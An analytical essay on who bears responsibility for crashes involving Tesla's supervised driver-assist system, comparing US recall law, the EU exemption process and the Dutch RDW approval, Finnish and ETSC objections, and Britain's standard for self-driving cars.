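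Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that there is no basis for punishing Tesla when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. This confuses a company's share of the fault with whether its conduct was reckless. Even a reckless company's share of the fault for a crash may be small because the driver behaved terribly. The court must decide whether Tesla's conduct meets Florida's standard for punitive damages.

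The jurors put more of the fault on the driver, as the experiments would suggest, but they also blamed the maker. Unlike participants in blame experiments, they had heard evidence about Tesla's marketing and McGee's lockouts. McGee was also nothing like the driver with two seconds to react. The verdict shows that a maker can share the blame with a careless driver, but it doesn't show how courts would treat a careful one.

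### If the maker had to pay

A law could go further and make the maker pay for every crash with its system on. Victims would have someone to claim from, and the maker would have a reason to fix the software. But McGee would then owe nothing, which seems wrong. Drivers who didn't have to pay might also supervise less carefully, putting cyclists at greater risk.

A better rule might depend on how much time an attentive driver would have had to react. In more than half of the Autopilot crashes for which NHTSA measured this, the driver had at least five seconds. Drivers could be held responsible for most of those crashes, though the maker might share the fault if it had ignored a record like McGee's. The maker would be responsible for the few in which the hazard was visible for less than two seconds. Courts would have to decide who was at fault in the crashes in between, and the maker would need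 to hand over its recordings.

The Chamber calls large awards for obvious human error an "innovation tax". A maker pays for crashes its system causes and gets nothing for those it prevents, so liability could keep a life-saving system off the market. A rough estimate suggests that ordinary claims wouldn't do that. Tesla's customers have about one major collision per 5 million miles with FSD (Supervised). If each cost $250,000 and Tesla paid for all of them, that would be 5 cents a mile, or $50 a month for someone who drives 12,000 miles a year. Tesla has charged $99 a month for the system, and owners' insurance should become cheaper if Tesla took over the risk. Punitive damages are harder to plan for. At 5 cents a mile, a $243 million award would equal the ordinary claims from nearly 5 billion miles.

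Compensation from the maker would resolve only part of the objection. If the maker paid the cyclist's family, the driver who had two seconds to react would be spared a lawsuit, but prosecutors could still charge her, and her neighbours might still think she had killed him. A court could clear her name by finding that no attentive driver would have reacted in time. Even then, the next driver would face the same impossible task, unless having to pay for such crashes led the maker to fix the swerve or stop relying on drivers to correct it.

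## How regulators weigh crash totals against reliance on drivers

Regulators decide whether a driver-assist system is allowed on the road. In the United States, a carmaker can sell one without prior approval, and NHTSA acts afterwards if it finds a danger, while the European Union requires approval first. Regulators in both places have dealt with FSD (Supervised), and neither treated a low crash total as enough.

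### The American test looks for a particular danger

American vehicle recalls are based on the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, which covers defects that create an "unreasonable risk" of crashes, injuries or deaths. NHTSA can order a manufacturer to tell owners about such a defect and fix it for free. The agency has to prove its case, and the manufacturer can fight a recall order in court, so most manufacturers agree to a recall before NHTSA orders one.

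A carmaker can't offset the risk from a defect against the crashes that the rest of the car prevents. For example, a car with excellent brakes still needs a recall if its fuel tank leaks.

In early 2022, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars with FSD Beta because they could roll through all-way stops on slow roads when they detected nobody moving nearby. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries caused by this, but it agreed to the recall after meeting NHTSA and removed the feature with a software update. Many people also roll through stop signs, so a comparison with human drivers might even have favoured the software.

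The recall didn't settle the harder case that Koopman and Widen imagined, in which rolling stops prevent more deaths than they cause. The word "unreasonable" leaves some room for that argument, but the benefit would have to come from the rolling stops themselves, so Tesla couldn't defend them by pointing to crashes that its software prevents on highways.

The same standard can apply to how a system relies on its driver. In the Autopilot recall of December 2023, NHTSA objected that the controls did too little to keep drivers engaged. The agency expects manufacturers to design for foreseeable misuse, so they can't defend a system solely by saying that the driver should have been watching.

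But nobody has to show before the sale that ordinary people can supervise the system, and nobody ever has to show that it prevents crashes. NHTSA learns about most dangerous behaviour from crashes and complaints, and by then customers may have been dealing with it for months. (American law does use an overall comparison elsewhere. A maker seeking an exemption from a federal safety standard can argue that its car is at least as safe overall as one that complies. No federal standard covers how a driver-assist system drives, so FSD (Supervised) has never needed an exemption.)

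State regulators can also act. In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had misled customers with the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. The department threatened a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licence to sell cars unless the company changed its marketing, and dropped the threat in February 2026 after Tesla did so. The case was about what the names led buyers to believe, so a low crash rate was not a defence. The names may also affect crashes, because a driver who thinks her car drives itself has less reason to watch the road.

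### What Europe requires of the system and the driver

UN Regulation 171, which came into force in September 2024, contains the main European rules for driver-assist systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New DCAS regulation adopted by UNECE* (2025). The system must check that the driver is engaged and warn her if she isn't, and the regulation limits the manoeuvres the system can start by itself. Most approved systems require the driver to keep her hands on the wheel, though authorities can already approve hands-free systems for motorways, as Traficom (2026), Finland's transport agency, explains.

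FSD (Supervised) didn't fit these rules, so Tesla asked for five exemptions. The comparisons in the table are with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features.

| What Tesla wanted the system to do | Some of the evidence it offered |
|---|---|
| Start manoeuvres by itself on highways without asking for hands on the wheel, if a camera can monitor the driver | 99% fewer minor collisions during highway lane changes |
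| Do the same on other roads | 95% fewer minor collisions during lane changes on those roads |
| Start manoeuvres even if the driver seems inattentive or is getting a warning | A warning preceded only 2.5% of lane changes |
| Corner harder than the rules allow | 55% to 75% fewer hard-cornering events |
| Exceed the detected speed limit in some cases to suit the traffic | No faster than the median car nearby in 98% of high-speed cases |

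Tesla's main argument is that rules written for step-by-step software don't suit its system, in which a neural network trained on human driving produces the car's path. Two officials of the Dutch vehicle authority RDW partly agree in their presentation *ADAS L2 developments* (Gouweleeuw and Mostert, 2026), because such a network can't always keep to fixed limits and tests of it are hard to repeat exactly. That could explain the request about cornering, but not the one about hands, since a maker can add a reminder to hold the wheel whatever software is steering. For the request about hands, Tesla relies more on its argument that strict rules discourage people from using a system that would make them safer.

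The third request bears most directly on supervision because it would let the car begin a manoeuvre when the driver is least ready to correct it. Tesla may have good reasons for the request, since a lane can end while a driver is looking at her radio, and some warnings are false alarms. The 2.5% figure shows that lane changes after a warning would be uncommon, but judging how dangerous they would be requires the collision rate for those that did follow one.

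### As safe as what?

Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law lets an authority exempt new technology from rules that it can't meet. The maker must explain why the technology is incompatible with those rules, describe what it has done to ensure "at least an equivalent level of safety", and present test results that prove this.

Under Article 39, the authority compares a driver-assist system with the requirements it would be waiving, so being safer than manual driving isn't enough. In an earlier example, there were 80 crashes per 100 million miles for manual driving with emergency braking, 70 for a permissive driver-assist system and 60 for a strict one. If only the strict system follows the existing rules, the permissive system fails Article 39 even though it is safer than manual driving.

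Tesla could reply that the permissive system prevents more crashes in total if drivers refuse to use the strict one. The wording doesn't make clear whether a "level of safety" can include how many people use a feature. Including usage would be an odd reading, though, because a maker could then justify removing almost any safeguard by showing that customers dislike it.

Most of Tesla's evidence compares FSD (Supervised) with manual driving. For the hands-free exemption, a better test would compare two groups of ordinary owners using the same software, one with reminders to hold the wheel and one without. The VDA study of hands-off driving comes closer, and found no delay in interventions when a camera monitored drivers' gaze. But it didn't test Tesla's combination of hands-free driving and automatic turns in a busy city.

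### Why the Dutch authority approved it

RDW approved Tesla's FSD Supervised on April 10, 2026, after more than 18 months of work. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes over 1,000 test runs and more than 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, in busy cities and extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving with the system in Europe. It checked how Tesla had collected the data, and its own experts reviewed the statistics.

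In April, RDW gave two main reasons: correct use of the system "makes a positive contribution to road safety" because it supports the driver, and strict, continuous driver monitoring made the system "safer than other driver assistance systems". In June, RDW changed the second claim to "at least as safe as" the others. The weaker wording is closer to what Article 39 requires and easier to defend.

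RDW compared test vehicles using FSD (Supervised) with recent European Teslas that didn't have it. This is a fairer baseline than the average American car, which Tesla uses in its advertising. But 1.8 million kilometres is too short a distance to reveal much about crashes. Tesla's European customers had one collision per 2.1 million kilometres of manual driving, so a system that was no safer would have about a 40% chance of covering 1.8 million kilometres without a collision. RDW's conclusion must therefore depend heavily on its test runs and on events short of a collision.

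Test drivers were also presumably trained, and they knew what they were testing. A person in her sixth month of commuting with the system may supervise it quite differently. RDW's reason depends on drivers using the system correctly, but its public explanation includes no estimate of how often they use it incorrectly.

By mid-June, nearly 40,000 Teslas in the Netherlands had driven about 24 million kilometres since the approval, and RDW reported no "relevant incidents". At the manual rate, they would have had about 12 collisions over that distance, so none would be a very good result. But RDW didn't explain which incidents it considered relevant, and the count may leave out collisions it blamed on other drivers.

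### Objections to the evidence

Six days after the approval, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) sent RDW nine questions, published as *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026). It asked for evidence of benefits beyond those of the emergency braking and lane keeping that EU law already requires. It also asked how RDW had assessed overreliance over days, weeks and months. Another question was how the system judges whether a driver's hands are free to take the wheel, which matters because a driver can watch the road while holding a phone or food.

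The request for a benefit goes further than Article 39, which requires only equivalent safety. But RDW had claimed a benefit, so asking for the evidence was fair. ETSC cited IIHS's finding that partial automation has no convincing benefit. That finding is a reason to doubt general claims about these systems, but it is based on much older ones.

Overreliance is a stronger objection because it also bears on equivalence. If drivers who never have to touch the wheel gradually become worse at taking over, the system could pass every track test and still be less safe than one that follows the rules. In *Tesla “FSD (Supervised)”* (2026), a letter to transport ministers, ETSC accepted that driver monitoring can reduce overreliance but wrote that nothing yet showed that it eliminates it. Requiring that would be too much to ask, since drivers also rely too much on approved systems, so the useful comparison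 is whether overreliance is worse with Tesla's system.

Other criticism concerned Tesla's honesty. When Tesla opened the approval process in November 2024, it sent RDW a link to its own safety report. Reuters later asked 11 traffic-safety researchers about Tesla's figures, and ten were critical, according to *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (Gore-Langton, 2026). One of Tesla's calculations assumed that Teslas with the software would replace every vehicle in the United States, including trucks and motorcycles, according to *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (NL Times, 2026).

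The Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, refused to reopen the approval. NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026) reported that RDW denied Tesla had given it misleading data. The researchers' objections to the advertising seem right, but they don't show that the approval was wrong if RDW relied on its own tests and European data. Outsiders can't check whether the tests and data were good enough, because RDW keeps commercially sensitive parts of the file secret.

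ETSC asked how RDW had dealt with NHTSA's investigations into red lights and poor visibility. RDW had already stated that the American and European versions are not comparable because their software and functions differ. If so, both the American investigations and Tesla's North American crash data may be of little use in judging European cars. A regulator can't reasonably use the American crash rates to support the system and then dismiss the American failures because the software is different.

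### Finland asks whether drivers can take over

Other EU countries could recognise the Dutch approval without waiting for a vote. Lithuania did so first and Estonia followed, according to ETSC's *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking* (2026). Belgium and Denmark joined them on June 10. ETSC (2026) reported that Denmark's motoring association had done its own assessment and found a serious error in the system's behaviour.

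Finland took longer and explained its concerns. Its regulator, Traficom, didn't dispute the safety benefits and thought the system often made safer decisions than a human. It still wanted to know whether drivers could monitor the system and intervene when needed, since that is "the system's primary means of risk management".

Traficom pointed out that a driver with her hands in her lap has to find the wheel before she can intervene, and that it may be turning while she reaches for it. Some Teslas have an unusually shaped wheel that is harder to grip. Finnish main roads also have bends, hills and ice, and the system can overtake on two-way roads where a hill hides oncoming traffic. Traficom wrote that the driver must be able to anticipate the system's mistakes because it can react faster than a person.

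Anticipating the system's errors is a lot to expect of a driver, since nobody can anticipate an error that gives no warning. Traficom proposed a more modest test, which would check that the system didn't reduce a driver's actual ability to control the car compared with systems already on the market.

Traficom's test applies Article 39's comparison to the driver's task instead of the crash total, so a system could fail even if its software made so few errors that crashes fell. Rejecting it for that reason would be strange if the lower crash rate were well established. But there is little European crash data, and an authority can measure the driver's ability to intervene before anyone gets hurt. Finland recognised the Dutch approval on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System* (2026).

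### The speed margin

Drivers could set the system to go up to 50% above the speed limit it detected, and this feature caused the most trouble, though it had little to do with drivers' attention. Traficom reported two justifications for it: the car might misread a sign and drive dangerously slowly, and a car that kept strictly to the limit could disrupt traffic that didn't. But the margin also allowed deliberate speeding, although in Finland the car couldn't exceed the motorway maximum of 120 kilometres per hour.

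Sweden and France were among the countries with concerns. Stan (2026) reported in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* that Germany's transport minister, Steffen Bilger, backed fast approval across the EU in October, after his ministry and Tesla had agreed on a 10% speed margin. Tesla also offered to rename the system Tesla Assisted Driving, because the ministry considered the old name misleading. Afonso (2026) reported in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* that RDW approved the lower margin in early November.

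On a street with a 50 km/h limit, the old margin above the limit allowed 75 km/h and the new one allows 55. Braking to a stop from 75 takes about 86% more distance than from 55, excluding reaction time. According to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*, the margin now resets to zero each time the car starts, and drivers must hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h. Warnings about inattention also come earlier.

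The European governments' objection resembles NHTSA's objection to rolling stops. In both cases, Tesla had designed the car to break a traffic law in a way that many people do, and regulators objected to that behaviour regardless of the overall crash rate. The European changes may also reduce crashes, but nobody had to show first that the 50% margin had caused any.

### The vote on December 15

As of December 5, 2026, the EU had not held the vote, which officials had first expected in October. The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reported in late November that the meeting would now be on December 15.

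Approval requires at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Germany and France together have about a third of that population, so without them nearly every other country would have had to vote yes. The French transport minister announced on December 4 that France would vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). France was once among the strongest critics, and it has asked Tesla for closer monitoring of the system on French roads.

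A rejection would end the Dutch approval and those of about a dozen other countries. Jakobi writes that this would happen after six months. He also cites a letter in which the European Commission said that everyone involved considered further technical changes necessary before approval. The version put to a vote may therefore differ from the one RDW tested.

Approval would affect other makers too. Under Article 40 of the same law, the Commission would have to start adapting the ordinary rules to the new technology. Traficom expects this to take around two years, after which every manufacturer could use the technology. ETSC objected in a letter to the Commission, *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026), that an exemption for one company would in effect decide EU policy behind closed doors. RDW's officials expect a public discussion, but only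 after the approval. ETSC wants it before the vote, which seems better because objecting will be harder once millions of drivers have the feature.

GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles, has adopted draft amendments that would loosen Regulation 171 and sent them on for a vote in June 2026. Norway's representative welcomed better driver monitoring but feared that hands-free driving and automatic manoeuvres would bring driver-assist systems too close to self-driving ones. According to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, the new rules rely mainly on the driver staying "visually engaged". ETSC objects that a person can look at the road while thinking about something else. The Swedish track experiments, in which drivers hit an obstacle they were looking at, support that objection.

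### Britain's standard for cars that nobody watches

ETSC also reported that the United Kingdom and Japan wanted to pause the UN work on driver-assist systems. Britain has a separate law for self-driving cars, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Its safety principles require these cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers and to make roads safer.

The first requirement is much stricter than matching the average driver. The second is a version of positive risk balance. A car that drove as well as a careful person could meet the first requirement but fail the second if it led to so much extra traffic that more people died.

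A maker cannot count a driver's corrections in the software's favour under either requirement. To qualify as self-driving under the British Act, a car must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone controlling it or monitoring it to intervene immediately. The supervised system in the first invented table would fail this test because it would crash 10,000 times without its driver.

Under the Act, a person in the driving seat of an authorised self-driving car is also generally not guilty of an offence for how the car drives itself, and a company takes responsibility instead. In such a car, the driver who had two seconds to correct a swerve would not face a charge of careless driving. This protection doesn't cover FSD (Supervised) because its driver must watch the road. Britain's standard doesn't forbid such systems, but it prevents a maker from using a good supervised record to tell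 people they can stop watching.

### What regulators check afterwards

The three regimes differ in who has to prove what:

| | What counts as proof | Who supplies it | Checks once cars are on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | An unreasonable risk from a particular defect | NHTSA, often using the maker's data | Crash reports, complaints, investigations and recalls |
| EU, under Article 39 | Tests showing at least the safety that the waived rules provide | The maker, with tests and checks by a national authority | Regular reports from the maker; the authority can investigate and impose measures |
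| Britain, for self-driving cars | The safety of a careful and competent driver, with nobody monitoring the car | The company seeking authorisation | Government monitoring, incident investigations and the power to withdraw authorisation |

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is poor. If nobody can tell whether a system makes driving safer, an American maker can keep selling it, while a European authority should refuse the exemption.

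Approval in Europe covers a product that keeps changing. RDW has Tesla report every month instead of every year, and Gouweleeuw and Mostert note that software updates affect the exemptions. Monthly reports will reveal a dramatic failure but are less likely to reveal a gradual decline in how well drivers supervise the system. Dutch customers drove about 11 million kilometres a month with the system in its first weeks. At the collision rate Tesla later reported for Europe, that would produce one or two collisions a month, so a doubling could easily be chance.

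RDW could learn more quickly from interventions, especially those that drivers make late. It could also compare how long drivers take to respond to warnings in their first and sixth months of using the system, which would help answer ETSC's question about overreliance. Tesla's cars already record much of the data needed.

Regulators will need investigations of serious crashes as well as statistics. ETSC points out that Europe has no Europe-wide equivalent of NHTSA or the NTSB to examine these systems. The NTSB needed a car's own records to discover that Ford's monitoring software had rated a driver attentive when he had barely looked at the road. If the same thing happened in Lithuania, the local police might have to work it out alone, and RDW, which approved the system, would be judging its own decision.
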